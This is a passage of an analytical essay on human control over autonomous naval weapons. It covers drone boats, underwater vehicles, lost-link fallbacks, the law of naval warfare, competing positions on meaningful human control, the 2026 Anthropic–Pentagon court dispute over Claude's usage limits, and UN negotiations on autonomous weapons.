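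The conditions at Bandar Abbas support this caution. American forces had been bombing the area for some time, and The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) suggests that the base had become a fairly safe place to try a new weapon, because the boats attacked in daylight. The submarine was out of the water for maintenance and couldn't move. CENTCOM's video doesn't show how much damage the boats did.

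Three hits are also a very small sample. If CENTCOM launched exactly three boats and each had the same independent chance of hitting, a true success rate of 37 per cent would still produce three hits about 5 per cent of the time, so the usual statistical standard would not rule out a rate that low. CENTCOM's statement gives the number of boats that hit the port but does not explicitly give the number launched.

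### When arriving is the attack

A vessel armed with missiles can sail into range by itself and still wait for a human to order the launch. An explosive boat attacks by reaching its target, so it has no separate firing step unless its designers add one. Schogol (2026), in *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes*, compares such boats to guided torpedoes. Because steering a one-way attack boat through the last hundred metres is using the weapon, the usual assurance that a vessel navigates autonomously while people control its weapons means little for these boats.

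People can still control the attack by choosing the target before departure, steering the boat by hand, or arming the explosive remotely. The boat could also stop outside the harbour until somebody approves the final run. If nobody responds, a boat that needs this approval doesn't attack, but one armed an hour earlier may carry on and explode.

The operator of an attacking uncrewed boat has much more time to decide than a crew defending a ship against a missile. At 35 knots, or about 18 metres per second, a boat takes more than four and a half minutes to cover its last 5 kilometres, while a sea-skimming missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about 17 seconds. The main argument for letting Phalanx and Aegis fire automatically is that people are too slow, and it hardly applies to a boat attacking a pier. The better argument for letting the boat finish the attack by itself is that an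 enemy may jam its link to the operator.

### Ukraine's Magura boats

Ukraine has far more experience attacking with uncrewed boats than the United States does. Its military intelligence service operates the Magura, a low, fast boat that carries explosives or, in later versions, missiles. On the night of 31 January 2024, several Maguras hit and sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* off western Crimea.

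By Ukrainian accounts, remote operators watch video from the boat's cameras over a satellite link and steer the boat into its target. Software may keep the boat on course during the long approach, but a person chooses the ship and controls the final run. The Maritime Executive credits Ukraine with controlling boats beyond the horizon and using swarming tactics to overwhelm defences. A swarm can be several boats with several operators, so swarming doesn't prove that software is choosing the targets.

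The Aviationist notes that some Ukrainian boats carry adapted heat-seeking air-to-air missiles. Ukraine said that Maguras used such missiles to shoot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and a fighter in May 2025. The operator positions the boat and decides to launch, and the missile then follows the aircraft by itself.

The evidence for human control is better here than for the Corsairs, because Ukrainian officers have described their work and released many videos. But most of it comes from Ukraine, which has good reason to publicise its successes and little reason to reveal how much the software does when Russian jamming cuts the link.

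### Under water

Radio control fails under water because sea water conducts electricity and absorbs the signal. A radio wave of *f* hertz loses about 63 per cent of its strength every 250/√*f* metres. At 1 megahertz that distance is 25 centimetres, so practically nothing is left at a depth of 10 metres. At 10 kilohertz it is 2.5 metres, so about 2 per cent of the signal's strength remains at the same depth, but such low frequencies carry very little data and require enormous transmitters.

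Sound travels much farther, but at only about 1,500 metres per second, so a question and answer over 15 kilometres takes 20 seconds. At that range, sound can't carry useful live video either. A vehicle can surface to use a satellite link, but surfacing makes it easier to find. An operator therefore can't normally supervise an underwater vehicle the way a Magura operator supervises a boat.

In September 2026, Iran said it had captured a Dive-LD, an American underwater vehicle made by Anduril, which had malfunctioned while surveying waters in the region. According to Military Times, CENTCOM replied that the vehicle was an older model with no classified sonar or radar equipment. The incident involved no decision to fire, but the operators had lost control of where the vehicle ended up.

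The U.S. Navy wanted its Orca, an uncrewed underwater vehicle about the size of a subway car, to secretly lay a planned mine called Hammerhead, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Hammerhead would work much like CAPTOR, the Cold War mine described earlier. People would choose the minefield, Orca would lay the mine, and the mine would select the submarine to attack.

A weapon that is out of contact can more easily hit a target in port. Hindustan Times' *What are Corsair sea drones?* reports that Ukraine said an underwater drone hit a Russian submarine at Novorossiysk in December 2025, and that Russia rejects the claim. If Ukraine's account is true, people could have chosen the moored submarine as the target before launching the drone, which would then only have had to reach it.

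The table marks each job as human, automatic or undisclosed. "Human" includes control from a distance.

| Case | Steering | Sensing | Target choice | Weapons release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ranger*, video released 2021 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably human, by remote signal |
| Saildrone, 2026 | Automatic | Undisclosed for the missile shots | Undisclosed | Human, through ARES; operator undisclosed |
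| Corsairs at Bandar Abbas, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Base almost certainly human; aim point undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Vessel with *Theodore Roosevelt* group, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, as is whether it is armed |
| Magura with explosives | Human, at least in the final run | Human, through cameras | Human | Human, by steering into the target |
| Magura with missiles | Human, at least in part | Human, then the missile's seeker | Human | Human |
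| Dive-LD, 2026 | Automatic | Automatic | None; survey mission | None; survey mission |
| Hammerhead laid by Orca (planned) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, in a minefield that people chose | Automatic |

### If the controlling ship goes silent

The point at which humans make the decision is easier to see when an uncrewed vessel loses its communications link than in normal operation. Suppose a destroyer sends an explosive boat at 35 knots against an enemy patrol ship at a pier 70 nautical miles away, a two-hour trip. After one hour the destroyer stops transmitting. It may have sunk, an enemy may be jamming the link, or the captain may have ordered radio silence. The boat's software probably can't distinguish these cases, so it follows the fallback instructions people loaded before departure.

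If the boat returns, the attack doesn't happen, and no machine has replaced the officer's decision with its own. But an enemy could then use a jammer to turn back every boat, and each would bring its explosives back towards friendly ships. The U.S. Navy faced a similar danger in August 1944, when it used radio-controlled explosive boats called Apex during the landings in southern France. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026), most of those near one group of beaches malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly vessels.

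Waiting also keeps the original decision intact, provided that the boat needs a new order before it continues the attack. If a timer restarts the attack instead, the boat acts on information that has aged during the wait. If events that would make the officer cancel, such as a ceasefire, happen at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance that none has happened after *t* hours is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. With an invented rate of 0.02 per hour, that chance is 98 per cent after one hour and 62 per cent after a day.

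An enemy can also capture a waiting boat. Military Times reports that two Iranian boats tried to seize an American Saildrone in the Strait of Hormuz before U.S. forces destroyed them.

If the officer chose the pier, continuing the attack is consistent with the original decision. The officer can no longer call it off, as with many missiles after launch, but the pier can't move, so the target is still the one the officer selected. If the officer chose the patrol ship, the coordinates of its berth don't reliably identify it, because another vessel may have taken its place. A careful planner could require the boat's camera to confirm the ship and set a time after which the order expires.

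If the patrol ship was already under way at 20 knots, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 4,300 square kilometres after an hour without updates. The boat would have to find it again, and the officer's decision would still determine which ship was attacked only if the software could tell that ship from others. Missiles that find their target after launch present the same difficulty.

A boat that searches for a new target is no longer carrying out the original decision. The commander may have approved such a search beforehand, but only for a kind of target in an area, so nobody would have selected the particular ship that the boat hit. Under the American directive, the boat would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

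Parts of this capability already exist. Janes describes a demonstration in which Saronic drew a search area on a map and a Corsair looked for anything inside it. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has described a need for boats that work together to detect and intercept uncooperative vessels "with minimal human oversight". Intercepting a vessel does not necessarily mean attacking it, and neither source says a Corsair has permission to attack what it finds.

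Another ship might also take over the boat, which would restore human control but might not preserve the first officer's decision. The officer on the second ship may not know why the first chose the target, or what has changed since. Somebody would need to decide in advance which ship takes control and how the boat would verify new orders. The Navy's planned Delegated Autonomy Levels could include such rules.

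Whoever sets the fallback therefore makes part of the decision to attack, possibly days before an officer selects a target. The Corsairs' fallback at Bandar Abbas is not in the public record. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that their software helps them navigate without communications or satellite positioning, so they may have been able to finish the attack after losing contact.

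## The dispute over how far autonomy in weapons use should extend

A boat that holds its course after losing its data link causes little controversy unless it is carrying a weapon. Automatic steering can still do harm. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) mentions uncrewed underwater vehicles that might damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters, and a collision can kill. But an operator who notices in time can turn a vessel round, and seafarers have long-established rules for deciding who was to blame for a collision. A surveillance program that mislabels a ship does no damage until somebody acts on the label, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong ship.

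Firing also raises a problem of responsibility. Devitt argues that people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, were capable of making it and could reasonably foresee the result. An officer who switches on an automatic weapon that then does something unforeseeable doesn't meet the last condition, and the engineer who designed it may not either. Even when a person decides to fire, though, no one may be held responsible for a mistake. Investigators knew who had turned the key on *Vincennes* and found no culpable conduct, but they could at least ask the captain for his reasons and judge them.

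A mistaken shot can also start or widen a war. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired for hours at radar contacts that were almost certainly not enemy boats. The commander on the scene soon reported doubts, but American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress authorised wider use of force on 7 August. People made that mistake, but if both sides had weapons that fired automatically, one side's might fire back after the other's mistaken shot before anybody had time to report a doubt. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego argues that removing people from the decision makes killing, and therefore going to war, easier.

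### The law of war at sea

Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack if the facts change.

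These rules look easier to follow at sea than in a city. Targets are usually ships, aircraft and missiles, and a warship has a recognisable outline and radar emissions. But a vessel's legal status also depends on what it is doing. A merchant ship is normally protected, but it can become a target if it carries enemy troops or takes part in an attack. An enemy warship stops being a lawful target if it surrenders. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects shipwrecked sailors and requires the parties to do what they can to find and rescue them after each engagement.

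A seeker that recognises a frigate by its shape might detect little difference after the crew has taken to the lifeboats. This hardly matters if two missiles arrive ten seconds apart, but it matters a great deal if a group of armed boats circles for an hour and attacks again whenever the ship is still afloat.

Proportionality depends on the expected civilian harm and military advantage of an attack. The sailors aboard an enemy warship are combatants, so if the ship is alone there is almost no civilian harm to weigh. If a passenger ferry is half a kilometre away, the attack could harm the civilians aboard. The military advantage may be large if the warship is about to launch missiles and small if a tug is towing it home. It also depends on the commander's plans, which a missile's sensors can't detect. A commander can estimate the advantage in advance for a whole class of ships, but the estimate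 will be inaccurate for some of them.

When a missile appears to be incoming, the main legal question is whether the track really is a missile. Accidents in which Phalanx rounds struck friendly ships show that precautions still apply to whatever lies behind the target. According to Anews, the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. That doubt is much more serious when a system must tell a ferry from a frigate than when it must assess a small object flying at twice the speed of sound.

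### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out reflexive approval. Devitt considers the phrase contentious because people disagree about what counts as meaningful.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher whom Devitt quotes, offers a more usable test. The person who verifies a target and starts an attack must have enough time to deliberate, be trained and well informed, and be accountable for the result. An officer with an hour to decide whether to attack a distant frigate can meet all these conditions. An operator of the Phalanx, an automatic gun, may be trained and accountable but has no time to deliberate when a supersonic missile approaches. Under this test, either the gun is unacceptable or the deliberation must happen earlier. Much of the dispute is about whether earlier deliberation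 is good enough.

### Human approval for each attack

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University defended the strict view in the 2025 INSS article that proposed human approval for targeting. They argued that only human reasoning can assess proportionality, the risk to bystanders and the legal category of a target. They accepted that approval causes delay but thought the delay would allow "more accurate discernment". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand expressed a similar moral view in NOTUS, saying that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

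One objection is that a ship may sink while its crew is still discerning. Annett and Giordano's answer works for the distant frigate, which ten more minutes may show to be a ferry, but not for the fast missile in the earlier time budget, which left the crew about seven seconds to decide.

Another objection is that automation bias can turn approval into a formality. This is a good reason to test crews and improve their displays, but not to remove crews from the decision, because even an imperfect check stops some errors.

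Annett and Giordano have since raised a third objection themselves. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they call the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". Like the critics of planning software, they argue that software may already have narrowed the options by the time an operator sees the request. But a final approval can still prevent an attack, so their argument is a stronger case for adding earlier human decisions than for dropping the last one.

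### Autonomy against missiles but not against people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest to military objectives. Cordula Droege, who heads its legal work, confirms in Playtech's *Crucea Roșie avertizează că armele autonome dezvoltate cu AI ar putea scăpa* that it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Devitt adds that the ICRC wants effective supervision and a way to switch the weapon off in time. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful control, and to restrict others.

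Automatic defence against missiles and drones fits these proposals fairly well. The targets have nobody aboard, the ship has little time to respond, and the crew can watch a small area for a short period. The case against autonomous attacks on people is partly practical, because software may not recognise a sailor who is surrendering, and partly moral. In *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the ICRC says that machines should never be given "life-and-death decisions".

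Crewed ships are a difficult case because a warship is a military object that may have 300 people aboard. A ban on targeting people could therefore still allow a weapon to select and sink a destroyer, provided its target was the ship. Protecting the crew would require an explicit ban on automatic attacks on crewed ships. The same rule would affect defence against helicopters and fast attack boats, which carry people too.

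Critics can also object that "defence" can be interpreted too broadly. A fleet might claim self-defence when it destroys a coastal launcher that has not yet fired. Defining the exception by the target, such as an uncrewed weapon already approaching the ship, would largely solve this. But the system would then have to correctly identify the target as uncrewed. *Gettysburg*'s crew believed they were shooting at cruise missiles when they hit a jet with two people aboard.

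### Judgement exercised in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks command can be meaningful even if nobody controls the weapon at the moment it fires. Devitt's model for this is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would similarly record what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for people to supervise well.

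Commanders would first follow the system through development, simulation, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that people would be accountable for its use. Simulators would slow down fast engagements so that officers could reason through each step, and compress weeks-long underwater patrols into sessions short enough to hold their attention. For swarms, developers would run many risky scenarios at full speed and show commanders the range of results.

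On a destroyer, such a directive might allow automatic fire for one hour, only against tracks above a certain speed and outside known air routes, and a named officer could cancel it. This resembles an Aegis doctrine statement with an expiry time and a record of the reasoning behind it. Under American policy, people can already exercise judgement in how they set up and use a weapon.

The medical comparison has weaknesses. Patients make choices about their own bodies, whereas a naval directive exposes other people, such as airline passengers, to a risk they never agreed to. A doctor can also notice that the patient's situation isn't the one the directive described. A missile can detect such a difference only if engineers foresaw it and built in a test for it. Expiry times and small areas reduce the problem by limiting how much can change. Devitt doesn't claim to have solved it, and offers a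 method without specifying the legal limits a particular weapon would need.

Annett and Giordano's newer, more mathematical proposal divides a system's behaviour into slow-changing parts, such as the commander's intent, and fast-changing parts, such as reactions to local conditions. A weighting function then strengthens or suppresses each part. But the article defines the result in two ways, as the system's actual behaviour and as supervisory constraints, and it reports no test. A navy would still need to check whether the chosen weights reproduced what the commander wanted.

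### Speed and jamming

The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that war may require "completely autonomous systems". The argument for this combines the claim that people will be too slow with the claim that jamming will cut them off, but the two claims support different conclusions.

Speed is a weaker argument for automatic attack than for automatic defence, but it still has some force. Wayne Hughes, a retired U.S. Navy captain who wrote the textbook *Fleet Tactics*, taught that the side that attacks effectively first usually wins. If an enemy fleet could find and fire at ships in one minute, a fleet that needed ten might not survive to fire back. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. But the slower fleet may spend much of its ten minutes searching for and identifying the enemy. Software could speed up that work and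 still leave an officer 30 seconds to approve the attack.

*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) describes Ukrainian drones that use AI to operate without human supervision when Russia jams their radios. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that software in many drones takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers in about 17 seconds. If a person has picked the tank or ship, the software is completing an attack that a human chose. Jamming is therefore a stronger argument for automatic guidance to a selected target than for letting a drone select a new one.

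Feldman and colleagues, one of whom works at the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, also want humans to supervise the machines. They propose that operators watch for patterns in how a group of weapons behaves, much as handlers once directed war elephants. They cite a battle in 331 BC in which Persian elephants lost their handlers and attacked their own side, and warn that a drone swarm cut off from its operators could attack "undesignated targets". Jamming cuts a swarm off in this way, so their comparison is also an argument against relying on full autonomy when communications fail.

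Admiral Daryl Caudle's plan for isolated American units is compatible with several of these views because it does not specify who or what may release weapons.

### An airliner and a warship

Two hypothetical cases show how well the distinction between defence and attack works. In the first, a destroyer's automatic defence system mistakes an airliner for a missile and shoots it down. In the second, an autonomous weapon finds, correctly identifies and sinks an enemy warship during a declared war, with no other vessel nearby.

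| Position | Airliner shot down in defence | Isolated warship sunk in attack |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves each attack | Wrong to leave the shot to a machine | Wrong unless a human approved it |
| Autonomy only against missiles and drones | Permitted use of the weapon, with a disastrous error | Not permitted, because the ship has a crew |
| Judgement in advance | Depends on how carefully officers allowed for air traffic | Acceptable if the orders covered this ship, area and time |
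| Full autonomy | A risk to weigh against the missiles stopped | Acceptable |

The defensive system kills hundreds of civilians, while the attack probably breaks no rule of distinction or proportionality. The purpose of a weapon is thus a poor guide to how much harm a mistake will do, and the amount of traffic within range is a better one. Suppose the defensive system mistakes one airliner in 100,000 for a missile, and 1,775 flights a week pass within range, the number recorded in one Gulf control area in July 1988. Over a six-month deployment, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 37 per cent if the crew left the automatic mode on throughout, but about 0.3 per cent if they used it for one hour a week.

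Setting the threshold for firing also involves a moral choice. Suppose an unidentified track is either a missile that will kill *a* sailors if the ship holds fire or an airliner with *b* people aboard, and suppose a shot always succeeds. Firing then leads to fewer expected deaths only if the probability that the track is a missile exceeds

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

With 290 people on the airliner and 37 sailors at risk, the number killed on *Stark*, the threshold is 89 per cent. With 300 sailors at risk, it is 49 per cent. Any threshold for automatic fire implies a trade-off of this kind, even if nobody discussed it, although the law doesn't reduce the decision to this calculation.

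There are still good reasons to treat defence and attack differently. A destroyer that waits for approval to shoot down an incoming missile could be destroyed, whereas an officer deciding whether to attack a warship can usually take a few minutes to examine it. Sinking a warship is also far more likely to start a war than destroying a missile. Neither reason shows that automatic defence is safe in crowded skies.

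The second case also looks easy partly because its description assumes the ship was identified correctly. If a person identified the ship and approved the attack, the machine did not really select the target. If software identified it, the answer depends on how often the software is wrong.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over the limits of autonomy reached the American courts, though it concerned language models rather than ship defences. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare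 and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run them, that using it would put troops and civilians at risk, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. Amodei objected to the technology of the time rather than to autonomous weapons in principle, so better evidence of reliability could remove the objection.

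Pete Hegseth, the secretary, said Anthropic was trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war and had demanded an approval role in operations. Michael later based the claim about an approval role on a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to a ban. The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, which would make the dispute mainly about who sets the limits.

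On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and formally designated it as one under two laws the following week. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts ruled differently on them.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its powers under the first law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Once the department had a model, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, and could enforce its bans only by contract. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a saboteur. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not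 a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the ruling cancelled the designation and made an earlier injunction permanent.

The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulation whatever the motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and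 upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision appears to be public.

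Neither court decided whether a weapon may select a target without human approval. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private company should not be able to intervene in a battle. But a restriction agreed in a contract beforehand is different from a veto during an operation, and a supplier may know its product's faults better than the buyer does. Anthropic could be right about reliability even if the military should decide how to fight. Amodei's statement gives no error rates for choosing targets, so outsiders can't use it to check the reliability claim.

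### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Before this year's review conference in Geneva, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

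Pressure for a treaty was considerable. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch wanted a new protocol negotiated within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, and says that armed forces could adopt the weapons so widely that later rules would not work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

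The conference ended early on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

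About a hundred states wanted a binding agreement. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one, and activists blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine depends heavily on drones with automatic guidance, so its position suggests that a country can use partial autonomy in war and still accept some limits.

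It is unclear how much any agreement would change at sea. The convention's existing rules on landmines expressly exclude anti-ship mines, and negotiators could make a similar exception for ship defences. States that lose patience could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China, which have some of the world's largest navies, joined neither of those treaties.

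### The facts that matter most

Some of this disagreement is about things navies could measure. The case for human approval depends on how many wrong recommendations trained crews would catch at sea, and how many good ones they would delay or reject. The case for allowing automatic defence only against missiles depends on how reliably a system can identify targets with nobody aboard.

The argument about judgement in advance depends largely on how often circumstances change between the officer's order and the shot in a way that would have made the officer cancel. The case for full autonomy depends on how often an enemy can cut the link in practice, and on whether software that then chooses its own targets makes fewer serious mistakes than software that turns back. Escalation is harder to measure, because exercises can't reproduce how a frightened government would respond to a sunken ship.

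Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a defence misidentifies fewer than one airliner in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 encounters without a mistake. At 1,775 flights a week, that would take more than three years. A ship could collect the data safely by running the software in the background, disconnected from the weapons, and recording when it would have fired.

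Better data on error rates would not persuade everyone, because some people think it is wrong for a machine to choose who dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a crew. A captain responsible for 300 sailors may find that objection hard to accept.
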